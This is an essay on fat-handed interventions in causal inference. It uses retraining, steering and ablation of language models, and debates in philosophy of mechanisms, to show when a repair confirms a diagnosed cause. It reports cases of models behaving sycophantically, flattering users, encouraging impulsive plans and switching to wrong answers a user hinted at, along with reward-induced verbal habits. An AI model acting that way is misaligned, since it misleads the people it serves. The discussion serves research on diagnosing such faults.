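# Fat-handed interventions: what retraining, fine-tuning and steering can show about the cause of a model's misbehaviour

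## Repairs to a language model as causal experiments

An intervention is a change made to a system from outside to see its effects. A fat-handed intervention is aimed at one part of the system but also changes other parts that affect the result. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, credits the name to Kevin Kelly and compares such an intervention to a hand that reaches for one chess piece and knocks over others.

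Philosophers of causation have studied fat-handed interventions since the early 2000s. The problem now arises for people who repair language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. When a model misbehaves, its developers look for a cause and change the model. If the misbehaviour stops, they tend to conclude that they found the right cause. They are using the repair as an experiment, and how good an experiment it is depends on what else the repair changed.

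### Weights, activations and the ways to change them

A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It produces a reply one piece at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer. Each piece of text passes through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its own contribution to the numbers. Part of this comes from attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier pieces of the text to the current one. The rest comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each piece separately and contains many simple units called neurons.

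The weights are the model's stored parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The activations are the values that the model computes from its weights on a particular input. A question about Paris and a question about income tax use the same weights but produce different activations.

Researchers looking for a concept such as politeness inside a model mostly study its activations. They often cannot match the concept to a single neuron, because networks encode more concepts than they have neurons and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They therefore look for a feature, which is a pattern across many activations that is strong when the concept is present and weak otherwise. In the simplest case the pattern is a direction, a fixed set of weights for the activations, and the feature's strength on any input is the weighted sum. A mechanism is the larger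 set of internal parts and interactions that produce a given behaviour, and a feature may be one of those parts.

Retraining and fine-tuning change the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its assistants. The developers start from a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and train it further on good responses written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developers update the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Retraining means repeating any of these steps with different data or rewards. Fine-tuning is retraining that starts from an existing model and continues on a chosen, usually small, set of data.

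Fine-tuning on a small dataset can have unintended effects. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) fine-tuned Meta's freely available Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering users, none of which contained a hint toward a wrong answer. In chat format, the tuned model nonetheless abandoned correct answers for wrong ones the user had suggested, at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

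In steering, the developer adds a vector, a list of numbers, to the activations at some layer while the model runs. This doesn't change the weights, so the model is exactly as it was before once the developer stops adding the vector. If z is the original activations and v is the vector, the model continues its computation from z + αv, where the number α sets the strength. A common way to obtain v, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is to run the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that bring out its opposite, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding v then pushes the model toward the behaviour, and subtracting it pushes the model toward the opposite.

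Ablation also works on a running model. The researcher neutralises one component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and then looks at how the model's answers change. In a variant called activation patching, the researcher replaces the output with the one the same component produced in a different run. Patching can show, for example, whether a head's response to one sentence in the prompt accounts for a change in the answer.

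### Why changing something is better evidence than watching it

A causal graph is a drawing of what affects what. It contains variables, meaning anything that can take different values, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. Scheines uses a graph with three variables:

Exposure → Infection → Symptoms

In this graph, exposure to a disease causes symptoms only through infection. To represent an experiment on infection, Scheines adds a variable for the intervention, whose only arrow goes into Infection. If the intervention completely determines who becomes infected, exposure no longer affects infection, so he deletes the arrow between them. He keeps the arrow from Infection to Symptoms, which is the one the experimenter wants to learn about.

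Intervening is useful because two things can occur together for several reasons. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or some third thing may cause both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so a falling needle is a good reason to expect bad weather. Pushing the needle down by hand tells a person nothing about the weather, because the needle's position no longer depends on air pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference. P(storm | reading = low) is the probability of a storm given that somebody observed a low reading, and it is higher than the ordinary probability of a storm. P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the probability given that somebody set the reading low, and it equals the ordinary probability.

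If X and Y still vary together after an ideal intervention on X, then X causes Y, because the intervention has removed every other explanation. This rule makes experiments valuable, but it holds only for an intervention that affects Y through X alone. A fat-handed intervention also affects Y in other ways.

A neural network suits this treatment because its developers can inspect and change every number in it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are two layers of activations and Y is the output. The graph is X → H₁ → H₂ → Y, and setting one neuron in H₂ to zero is an intervention on H₂. The weights are part of the functions f₁, f₂ and f₃, not variables, so ablation and steering change the value of a variable, while fine-tuning changes how the variables affect one another.

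The barometer problem also arises inside networks. In multiple-choice tests, Gupta and colleagues found attention heads that attend strongly to the letter of the wrong option a user has suggested. Those heads might be causing the model to favour that option, or they might attend to the letter because the model is already about to choose it. The study therefore treats the heads' attention only as a description and bases its causal claims on interventions.

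Probes raise a similar difficulty. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to flatter the user. A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain the information but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, not that the model uses it. Researchers therefore often follow a probe with a change to the model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It used probes to find a small group of heads in Google's Gemma-3 model that carry information about sycophancy, then steered model components to see whether the behaviour shifted. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) instead chose heads by measuring their causal effect on long answers. In three language models, steering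 those heads worked better than steering heads chosen by probes.

### Diagnosis, fix, confirmation

After a failure, investigators compare the bad outputs with good ones and name a mechanism they think caused it. They make a change aimed at that mechanism, and when the misbehaviour stops or becomes rare, they take the diagnosis as confirmed.

Researchers have built much of the field around this sequence. A survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts its methods into "Localizing (Diagnosis)" and "Steering (Intervention)". In one of its examples, Gao and colleagues studied neurons that are unusually active when a model invents facts. When they suppressed those neurons, the model invented fewer facts, which the survey counts as validation of the neurons' causal role. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states the principle behind such tests: if an internal feature is a cause,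 changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Investigators who already have a working fix reason in the opposite direction, from the changed behaviour back to the cause. The same survey warns that steering may suppress the symptoms and leave the underlying computation unchanged.

Gao's team at least altered the neurons they suspected, whereas companies that repair a product usually change much more at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its early assessment was that several changes, harmless individually, had together caused the behaviour. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,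 which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes together, so the more balanced answers that followed are equally consistent with blaming the ratings, the update's changes to memory or its fresher data.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more careful search for the cause of a less serious fault. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the company noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4. It found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". It also found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

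OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. The post reasonably attributes the fall to the withdrawal, but the fall is weak evidence that the reward caused the habit. Two thirds of the goblin mentions came from that personality, so removing it would have cut the count whatever had taught the model the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before the investigators traced the cause, and its training data contained many goblins. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to keep the creatures out of GPT-5.5's answers. It also removed the reward from its training process and filtered out examples with creature words. These two training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and even if a later model didn't mention goblins, we couldn't tell which of the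 two had worked.

In both cases OpenAI blamed something in the training process. Investigators reason the same way when they blame a part of the network itself, and an invented case makes this reasoning easier to examine.

### The flattering assistant

Suppose that a company tests its assistant on dialogues in which the user is wrong about something. The assistant flatters the user and leaves the error uncorrected in 40% of them. The investigators find a feature in the model that is strong during the flattering replies and weak during the others. They call it "agree with the user" and conclude that it produces the flattery. The company then fine-tunes the assistant on corrected dialogues in which the reply politely points out the user's error. The investigators repeat the test and find that the rate of flattery has fallen to 4%. They report that the "agree with the user" feature was the cause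 and that the retraining has dealt with it.

The company, the feature and the figures are made up, though researchers have found similar things in real models. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) scores how sycophantic a model is by adding up the activations of particular features. Gupta and colleagues studied cases in which a hint toward a wrong option had made a model switch from the right answer to the hinted one. They patched eight attention heads with the outputs those heads gave without the hint. This restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of cases across three models, while patching eight randomly chosen heads restored it in at most 8%.

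Those were multiple-choice tests. When the models answered in their own words, as the invented assistant does, the same heads contributed only modestly to the sycophancy. Other studies that Gupta and colleagues list have located sycophancy elsewhere, such as in late layers where a user's opinion overrides what the model has learned, or in heads that detect errors, so real investigators would have had several possible causes to consider.

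The investigators' account of their own repair is a short causal graph:

Retraining → "agree with the user" feature → flattery

The researchers know that they retrained the model, and they know from their counts that its flattery fell from 40% to 4%. What does that fall show about the feature between the retraining and the flattery?

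## What makes an intervention fat-handed

The fall from 40% to 4% shows that something about the retraining reduced the flattery. To conclude that the "agree with the user" feature was responsible, we would need to know that the retraining could not have reduced the flattery in any other way. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions an experiment must satisfy to support such a conclusion. A fat-handed intervention fails one of them.

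### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward's theory starts from the idea that if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way will change Y. *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) uses a barometer to explain why it matters how X is changed. Lowering the air pressure would move the barometer's needle and also bring on a storm, but the needle would not have caused the storm.

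The definition in the 2003 book, which Baumgartner quotes in full in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, excludes experiments of this kind. It involves a target X, an outcome Y and a variable I that represents what the experimenter does, such as giving a drug or withholding it. I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I works as a switch for the other causes of X. For certain values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on anything else that used to affect it.
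3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every variable that causes Y by a path that does not go through X.

Condition 1 requires only that the experimenter change the target. If the retraining had left the agreement feature unchanged, it could not have tested the feature, however much the flattery decreased.

Condition 2 is the switch condition, which Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* illustrates with wine and heart disease. Wine drinking and heart disease might go together only because a person's social and economic position affects both. In a trial that assigns people at random to drink wine or not, their position no longer affects who drinks. The experimenters don't need to know whether it ever did, because random assignment cuts off all the usual causes of wine drinking.

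Condition 3 is the exclusion condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes a drug that has no effect on an illness, although patients who receive it recover more often because being treated has a placebo effect. Taking the drug correlates with recovery even if the experimenter assigns it at random, because giving the drug affects recovery by a path that bypasses the drug itself.

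In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel define a fat-handed intervention as a cause of X that breaches the exclusion condition by causing Y along two or more paths. They call the opposite "surgical". By Woodward's definition, a fat-handed intervention is not an intervention, but the term is still used.

The exclusion condition allows some changes besides the one in X. Woodward exempts variables that lie between X and Y, since X has to affect Y through something. If switching off the agreement feature removes the compliments at the start of a reply, and a reply without compliments is more likely to contain a correction, then the compliments are part of how the feature affects corrections. He also exempts variables between I and X, provided that they affect Y only through X. For example, a pill has to dissolve before the drug can reach the blood,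 but this doesn't invalidate a drug trial. Air pressure isn't exempt in the barometer case because, although it lies between the person's action and the needle, it also causes the storm independently of the needle.

Condition 4, the independence condition, requires that the experimenter's choice isn't correlated with anything else that affects the outcome. Doctors violate it if they give a new drug mainly to their healthier patients, who would have recovered more often anyway.

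None of the four conditions includes a claim about whether X causes Y, so an experimenter can check them before the experiment has settled that question. Checking them does require other causal knowledge. The exclusion condition requires the most, because it is a claim about every path by which the experimenter's action might affect the outcome.

### Two ways around the target

Scheines distinguishes two forms of fat-handed intervention. In one, the intervention acts on the outcome directly:

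I → X and I → Y

In the other, it acts on the outcome through another variable, Z:

I → X and I → Z → Y

In both cases X and Y will vary together after the intervention, even if X has no effect on Y. Scheines calls the direct form "fatal to causal inference". He thinks researchers can handle the form with Z by measuring Z and conditioning on it, which means checking whether X and Y still vary together among cases with the same value of Z. In the drug example, Z might be how strongly a patient expects to recover. The researchers could ask patients about this and compare those who have the same expectations but differ in whether they took the drug.

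This remedy requires researchers to know about Z and to have cases in which X differs while Z stays the same. If every patient who takes the drug expects to recover and no other patient does, researchers cannot compare treated and untreated patients who have the same expectation.

Whether a path counts as direct also depends on which variables the researchers put in the graph. Eberhardt makes this point about causes in general. In a graph with only x and z, x may be a direct cause of z, but it becomes an indirect cause once somebody adds a variable y between them. Similarly, a path from I to Y that looks direct may run through patients' expectations, which researchers can measure if they think of it. The direct form is fatal because the researchers have no data on the second path, but in some cases they could get that data.

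### What the retraining did to the assistant

Suppose that the retraining changed two things in the invented assistant. It switched the agreement feature off, and the feature now stays off whatever the user writes. The corrected dialogues also gave the model a fact-checking habit, a computation that compares the user's claim with what the model learned in training and makes a correction more likely when the two disagree. The causal graph therefore has two paths:

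Retraining → "agree with the user" feature → flattery

Retraining → fact-checking habit → flattery

The rate of flattery depends on both:

| | Fact-checking habit off | Fact-checking habit on |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement feature on | 40% | 9% |
| Agreement feature off | 31% | 4% |

The investigators compared the model before retraining, when the feature was on and the habit was off, with the model afterwards, when the feature was off and the habit was on. Flattery fell from 40% to 4%, and they credited the feature with the whole fall of 36 percentage points. Switching off the feature alone would have reduced flattery by only 9 points, from 40% to 31%. Adding the habit alone would have reduced it by 31 points, to 9%.

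These two reductions add up to 40 points rather than 36, because either change alone would have prevented some of the flattering replies. For the same reason, switching off the feature when the habit is already there reduces the flattery by only 5 points, from 9% to 4%. The feature's share of the 36 points is therefore between 5 and 9, depending on which change we count first.

The investigators were right that the feature caused some flattery, but their evidence would have looked the same if it had caused none. If switching off the feature alone had left the rate at 40%, and the habit alone had lowered it to 4%, they would still have measured 40% before the retraining and 4% afterwards.

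The fact-checking habit is a Z in Scheines's sense, so the investigators could in principle condition on it by comparing two models that differ in the feature but not in the habit. They can't do this with the models they have, because the original has only the feature and the retrained model has only the habit. They would need a further intervention to produce a model with both or neither.

The combination with both the feature and the habit on would also test the exclusion condition. Suppose the investigators retrained the model but kept the feature on by some other means. If the retraining worked only through the feature, the rate would stay at 40%. In the example it falls to 9%, so the retraining must affect the outcome by another path.

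Baumgartner describes this test in general terms. To find out whether I affects Y by a path that bypasses X, an experimenter uses a second intervention on X to break the connection through it, then checks whether changing I still changes Y. Baumgartner uses the test to object to Woodward's theory. The second intervention can be trusted only if it also meets the four conditions, and checking that takes a third intervention, which needs checking in turn, and so on without end. He concludes that nobody who relies on Woodward's definitions could establish a causal relation in a finite number of steps. He argues that neither drawing on earlier causal knowledge nor simply assuming that the conditions hold would rescue the theory.

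He objects to a theory that defines causation through interventions and interventions through causation. He doesn't think the objection undermines experimental methods that take causation as a basic notion, such as Pearl's. But it does mean the investigators can't establish from the before-and-after figures alone that the retraining was surgical. They need independent knowledge of what the retraining changed.

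### Fat-handed for one outcome and not for another

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article contrasts Woodward's definition of an intervention with Pearl's. Pearl describes a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable. Intervening on X means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the others unchanged, without reference to any particular outcome. Woodward defines an intervention on X only with respect to a second variable Y, so the same action may count as an intervention for one outcome but not for another.

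A side effect therefore harms the inference only if it affects the outcome. Suppose the retraining also made the assistant use British spelling. Spelling doesn't influence whether a reply corrects the user's error, so this change doesn't affect the investigators' conclusion about flattery. But if they were studying how natural American users find the replies, the retraining would be fat-handed in another way, because the spelling could affect the users' ratings.

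The number of side effects is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an experiment. A repair may support a sound inference about its target even if it also alters thousands of variables that have no influence on the outcome. But altering a single extra variable can make the result misleading if that variable matters as much as the fact-checking habit does.

Whether an intervention is fat-handed also depends on its target. If the investigators had claimed only that the feature and the habit together accounted for the flattery, both paths would have gone through their target. The retraining would then have been a surgical intervention on the pair, provided that it had no third path to the flattery. But they made a claim about the feature alone, and their experiment did not separate the feature from the habit.

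### Hard and soft interventions

A fat-handed intervention changes variables besides its target. People sometimes confuse it with a soft intervention, which leaves its target partly under the control of other causes.

In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines define two kinds of intervention at opposite ends of a range, structural (or hard) and parametric (or soft). In a hard intervention, the experimenter takes full control of the target, as when a coin toss alone decides which patients receive a drug. In a soft intervention, the experimenter shifts the target but leaves its usual causes working. In their example, assigning people's incomes at random would be enormously expensive, and unethical if it left anyone with too little to live on. Adding $10,000 a year to what people already earn is easier to justify, and their incomes still depend on their education and their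 parents' wealth.

The difference is easy to express in probabilities. Suppose that social position affects both income and health, and that income also affects health. Without any intervention, the joint distribution of the three variables is

P(position) × P(income | position) × P(health | position, income)

A hard intervention on income replaces the middle term with P(income | I = on), so position no longer affects income. A soft intervention replaces it with P(income | position, I = on), so position still affects income, but the resulting incomes are different. The other two terms stay the same in both cases.

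Researchers make both hard and soft interventions on language models. Setting an attention head's output to zero is a hard intervention on that output, because it is then zero whatever the prompt. Adding a vector to the activations is a soft intervention, because the activations still depend on the prompt.

Baumgartner and colleagues point out that whether an intervention is hard or soft is independent of whether it is fat-handed. An intervention is hard if it meets the switch condition, and surgical rather than fat-handed if it meets the exclusion condition. Suppose the people who received the extra $10,000 also received free health insurance. The intervention on income would be soft and fat-handed, because insurance can improve health by a path that doesn't go through income. If the experimenter assigned whole incomes at random and gave free insurance to everyone with a high one, the intervention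 would be hard and fat-handed for the same reason.

The vocabulary is confusing because Pearl and Eberhardt call hard interventions "surgical". Eberhardt and Scheines define both hard and soft interventions as direct causes of the target and of nothing else, so their definitions exclude fat-handed interventions. They add in a footnote that a fat-handed intervention may manipulate two variables in a correlated way, and that their results don't hold in general for such cases.

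Woodward's definition admits only hard interventions, but a soft one can still give the right answer if it meets the exclusion condition. Scheines shows this for linear systems, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. Suppose that the intervention I affects X with strength a, that X affects Y with strength b, and that some unmeasured variable affects both X and Y. The correlation between I and X is a, and the correlation between I and Y is ab. Dividing the second by the first gives b, the effect the researcher wanted to know, even though the unmeasured variable still affects X during the intervention. Economists use the same method and call I an instrumental variable.

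The intervention is fat-handed if there is also a direct path from I to Y, with strength c. The correlation between I and Y is then ab + c, and dividing by a gives b + c/a. With a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.7, but the true effect is 0.1. The error, c/a, is larger when the intervention has less influence on its target. A repair that barely changes the suspected mechanism but has a strong side effect will make the mechanism look far more important than it is.

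### Treatment bias

An experiment can also go wrong when some other variable affects both the intervention and the outcome. Scheines calls this problem treatment bias.

Suppose the company gives the repaired assistant to its business customers and leaves the old one with everybody else. Business customers may ask more factual questions, which attract less flattery from any assistant. The repaired assistant would then flatter less even if the repair had done nothing, because the kind of customer affects both who receives the repair and how much flattery occurs. Researchers can handle this as they would a fat-handed intervention that works through Z, by comparing customers of the same kind. Scheines considers treatment bias fatal when the outcome itself influences the intervention. This would happen if a company retrained whichever versions of its assistant had flattered most in the previous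 week. Some of those versions would have had an unusually bad week and would have improved without retraining.

Treatment bias violates the independence condition, and so does a fat-handed intervention that works through Z, because an intervention that causes Z will also be correlated with it. In treatment bias, something else affects the intervention, and researchers can prevent this by choosing at random which customers receive the repair. Random assignment does not remove the extra path in a fat-handed intervention, because that path starts from the intervention itself.

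Developers of language models can often avoid treatment bias by running the old and new models on the same prompts. The investigators in the example did this when they repeated their test, but their comparison was still fat-handed.

### Ambiguous manipulation

Sometimes, unlike in the cases so far, it is unclear what setting the target to a given value means, because the target summarises several other variables and different states of those variables can give it the same value. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it gives the target doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect.

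Their example is an invented study of cholesterol. Researchers find that people with high total cholesterol have more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol consists of two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Each kind can be low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is different in each of the four cases:

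| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor wants to know how likely a patient is to develop heart disease if she sets the patient's total cholesterol to medium. She could reach that level by raising HDL and lowering LDL, which gives a probability of 0.1, or by lowering HDL and raising LDL, which gives a probability of 0.8.

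The doctor can't get the answer from observation either. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently. About 48% of the population then have heart disease, compared with about 61% of people with medium total cholesterol. The 61% is an average over two groups, the larger of which has high LDL, and it doesn't predict the result of either treatment. One treatment would bring the patient's risk well below 48%, and the other would raise it well above.

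According to Spirtes and Scheines, the doctor could truthfully give both possible results or say that she can't tell. If she had some idea of how likely each treatment was to affect HDL and LDL in each way, she could calculate an average. A single figure would be misleading if presented as the effect of medium cholesterol, but that is what a randomised trial would produce. Everyone in the trial would receive a particular treatment, and the results would not show that another way of reaching the same total could have had the opposite effect.

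Setting a summary variable doesn't always have an ambiguous effect. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 when both kinds of cholesterol are low, 0.3 when only one is high and 0.8 when both are. Setting total cholesterol to medium then gives 0.3 however the doctor does it. Its effect on another illness may still be ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines include an illness that affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium depends heavily on how the doctor does it. Whether an intervention's effect is ambiguous, like whether the intervention is fat-handed, depends on the outcome in question.

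The same treatment can be fat-handed or ambiguous, depending on which variable the researchers are targeting. Suppose a diet lowers both LDL and HDL. If the target is LDL, the diet is fat-handed because it also affects heart disease through HDL. If the target is total cholesterol, the change in HDL is part of the change in the target, not a side effect. The diet is then ambiguous, and the researchers' mistake is to assume that all ways of lowering total cholesterol have the same result.

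The agreement feature could be ambiguous in the same way. Its strength is a weighted sum of activations, and many different sets of activations can give the same sum. With two activations, each with a weight of 1, a strength of 6 could come from 6 and 0, from 0 and 6, or from 3 and 3. If the flattery depends only on the sum, every way of reducing the feature's strength to zero will have the same effect on the flattery. If it also depends on the separate activations, two investigators could both report that they had switched the feature off and find different rates of flattery.

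An investigator who knows about the separate activations can say which ones she changed, but she still can't change the sum while holding every activation fixed. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience, and Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that it can make a surgical intervention impossible even in principle.

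## Variables that cannot be changed separately

A better experiment could have separated the agreement feature from the fact-checking habit, because a model can have either one without the other. But the feature supervenes on the activations that compose it, so no experiment can change the feature without changing at least one of them. The activations can change without changing the feature's strength.

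The exclusion condition requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through its target. But weakening the feature also changes activations, which affect the model's flattery. If the activations count as a second path, every intervention on the feature is fat-handed, however carefully it is done. Philosophers of science encountered this problem when they asked how biologists discover the parts of a mechanism.

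### Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism

When something touches a Mimosa plant, its leaves fold. Baumgartner and Gebharter describe how cells in the leaf joints release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The touch causes the folding, but these three processes make it up. Philosophers call this second relation constitution, and most think it isn't a kind of causation.

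Many other processes go on in a plant while its leaves fold, so a biologist needs a way to tell which ones belong to the mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A process in some part of the plant belongs to the mechanism if the biologist can change the folding by intervening on the process and change the process by intervening on the folding. She might block the potassium channels and see whether the leaves still fold, then touch the plant and see whether the cells release potassium.

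Each half of the test rules out some factors. Blood flow in the brain increases when a person performs a mental task, but preventing the increase doesn't stop them from performing it, so Craver doesn't count the blood flow as part of the mechanism. A person also needs a beating heart to complete a half-written word. Craver counts the heartbeat as a background condition because, as Krickel explains in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, nobody can change the heartbeat by changing how the person completes words. *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* (Serban and Holm, 2020) attributes the test's popularity partly to how well it seems to fit the way life scientists work.

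Craver took his notion of an intervention from Woodward. Both halves of the test therefore need interventions that meet the exclusion condition.

### Why every cause of the whole also causes a part

Felipe Romero, in a 2015 paper, and Baumgartner and Gebharter, in theirs, argued that nobody can carry out the half of the test that starts from the whole. Applied to the Mimosa, the argument has five steps:

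1. Suppose that touching the plant causes its leaves to fold.
2. The folding supervenes on the processes in the cells. Whenever the touch changes the folding, at least one of those processes must change too. Suppose it is the release of potassium.
3. The touch therefore makes a difference to the potassium as well as to the folding. In Woodward's theory a cause is something that makes a difference in this way, so the touch causes both.
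4. There are three ways to draw this as a graph. The touch could cause the folding, which causes the release of potassium. It could cause the release, which causes the folding. Or it could cause each of them separately.
5. The folding and the release can't cause one another, because one is part of the other and they happen at the same time. The touch must therefore cause each of them separately.

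The touch then affects the potassium by a path that doesn't go through the folding, which violates the exclusion condition. The same argument applies beyond this example, so every cause of a whole also causes one of its parts by a separate path.

No process can pass Craver's test for belonging to a mechanism. If passing is necessary, no mechanism has any parts. If passing is only sufficient, as Craver says, the test is useless, because it never identifies a part.

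Step 5 is the easiest to dispute. It rests on the idea that a cause and its effect must be distinct events, which the philosopher David Lewis defended by pointing out that saying a whole sentence doesn't cause a person to say its first half. Bert Leuridan rejects step 5 and treats constitution as causation in both directions. Baumgartner and Gebharter accept that this would rescue Craver's test, but they point out that the resulting causal graph would be odd, because a whole and its parts would cause each other instantaneously, in a loop.

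Some also dispute whether the term "fat-handed" suits these cases. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, say that a fat-handed intervention is a problem when it changes two variables that could each have produced the effect independently. In the earlier drug example, the patients' expectations could have improved their health even if the drug did nothing. A whole and its parts don't compete in this way. The release of potassium is part of the folding, so it is not an alternative explanation of what the folding does.

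### Woodward's amendment

Woodward has since changed his definition to allow for supervenience. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, he wrote in 2015 that an intervention on a higher-level variable should also count as an intervention on whatever that variable supervenes on. A path from the intervention to the outcome may now go through the target or through the variables that make it up, and the independence condition has a similar exception. Baumgartner and colleagues call such interventions "permissibly fat-handed".

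A doctor can't lower a patient's total cholesterol without lowering LDL or HDL. Under the 2003 definition, the effect of LDL on the heart could count as a path that bypasses total cholesterol, but under the amended definition it doesn't. If the drug she uses also thins the blood, the intervention is still fat-handed in the harmful sense, because blood thickness isn't part of total cholesterol. The amendment doesn't make the manipulation less ambiguous, so the doctor still needs to know whether she lowered LDL or HDL.

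Baumgartner and Gebharter found that the amendment didn't fix Craver's test. If a biologist may change the parts along with the whole, then touching the plant counts as a legitimate intervention on the folding, and it also changes the potassium. Woodward's theory then implies that the folding causes the release of potassium, which most philosophers of mechanisms deny. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add that X causes Y only if it is possible to change X and see Y change at a strictly later time. A whole and its parts always overlap in time, so neither causes the other.

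Baumgartner and colleagues also object to using the amendment to discover the parts of a mechanism. The biologist may treat the touch as a permissible intervention only if the folding supervenes on the release of potassium. But she was doing the experiment to find out whether the release is part of the folding, so she has to assume the answer. This doesn't count against the amendment itself because, as Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge, Woodward proposed it for testing causal claims about systems that contain supervenient variables, not for finding out what those variables supervene on.

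### The amplifier, the heat sinks and the hammer

Without the restriction, any common cause of a whole and a part would be enough to show that the part belongs to the mechanism. Baumgartner and colleagues use an amplifier to explain why this would be too permissive. The amplifier has two transistors. The first amplifies a signal and passes it to the second, which amplifies it again, and the total gain is the sum of the two. Each transistor produces heat and has a heat sink to carry it away. The first heat sink works, but the second is broken and has come loose from its transistor.

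Switching on the voltage starts the amplification and also warms the working heat sink, which doesn't amplify anything. The heat sink warms up because the first transistor is working, and would be just as warm with the loudspeaker disconnected. If somebody then hits the amplifier with a hammer and smashes both the loose heat sink and the first transistor, the gain changes, but not because of the damage to the loose heat sink.

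Baumgartner and colleagues exclude both cases with the idea of a horizontally surgical intervention. An intervention on a part is horizontally surgical with respect to the whole if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes a change in the part.
2. If it changes both the part and the whole, the two changes happen at the same time.
3. It directly changes at most one thing on each level below the whole.

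The working heat sink fails the second condition because it warms up only after the transistor has started to amplify. The hammer fails the third condition because it directly changes two things on the same level. An intervention that meets all three conditions may still change the whole, the part, and some smaller component of the part, since these are on different levels.

Baumgartner and colleagues prove that if such an intervention changes a part and the whole, the part belongs to the mechanism. If it didn't, the change in the whole would still have to come with a simultaneous change in something that does belong to the mechanism, on the same level as the part. Because the two changes on that level would be simultaneous, neither would cause the other, so the intervention would have to cause both directly, which breaches the third condition.

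They illustrate this with a rat finding its way through a water maze. A researcher pricks its hippocampus, a brain region that maps the surroundings, with a needle, and both the map-making and the oxygen in a nearby blood vessel change. The oxygen isn't part of the map-making, so if the two changed at the same time, the needle must also have changed the firing of the neurons. It therefore wasn't horizontally surgical.

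The proof is sound if we accept its premises, which are demanding. A researcher must know which things are on the same level and which changes were simultaneous. She must also be able to change one part without directly changing its neighbours, which is the ordinary problem of avoiding fat-handed interventions. Baumgartner and colleagues admit that interventions this precise may not always exist.

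### Treating the fat hand as evidence

Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest another way to find the parts, which relies on fat-handed interventions being unavoidable. Suppose biologists keep finding new ways to make the Mimosa fold, and each one also changes something in the cells of its joints. If the folding and the cells' activity merely shared a few causes, the biologists should eventually find a cause of the folding that does not affect the cells. If they never do, the best explanation is that the cells' activity is part of the folding.

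This is an inference from many failed attempts, and the next attempt might succeed. Krickel doubts that scientists reason like this. She also objects that the criterion applies to a set of parts as a whole and doesn't show which parts belong in it. In her example, hitting a car with a huge hammer stops it but also breaks the windshield. A list of the car's working parts that included the windshield could still pass the test, since every way of stopping the car changes something on the list.

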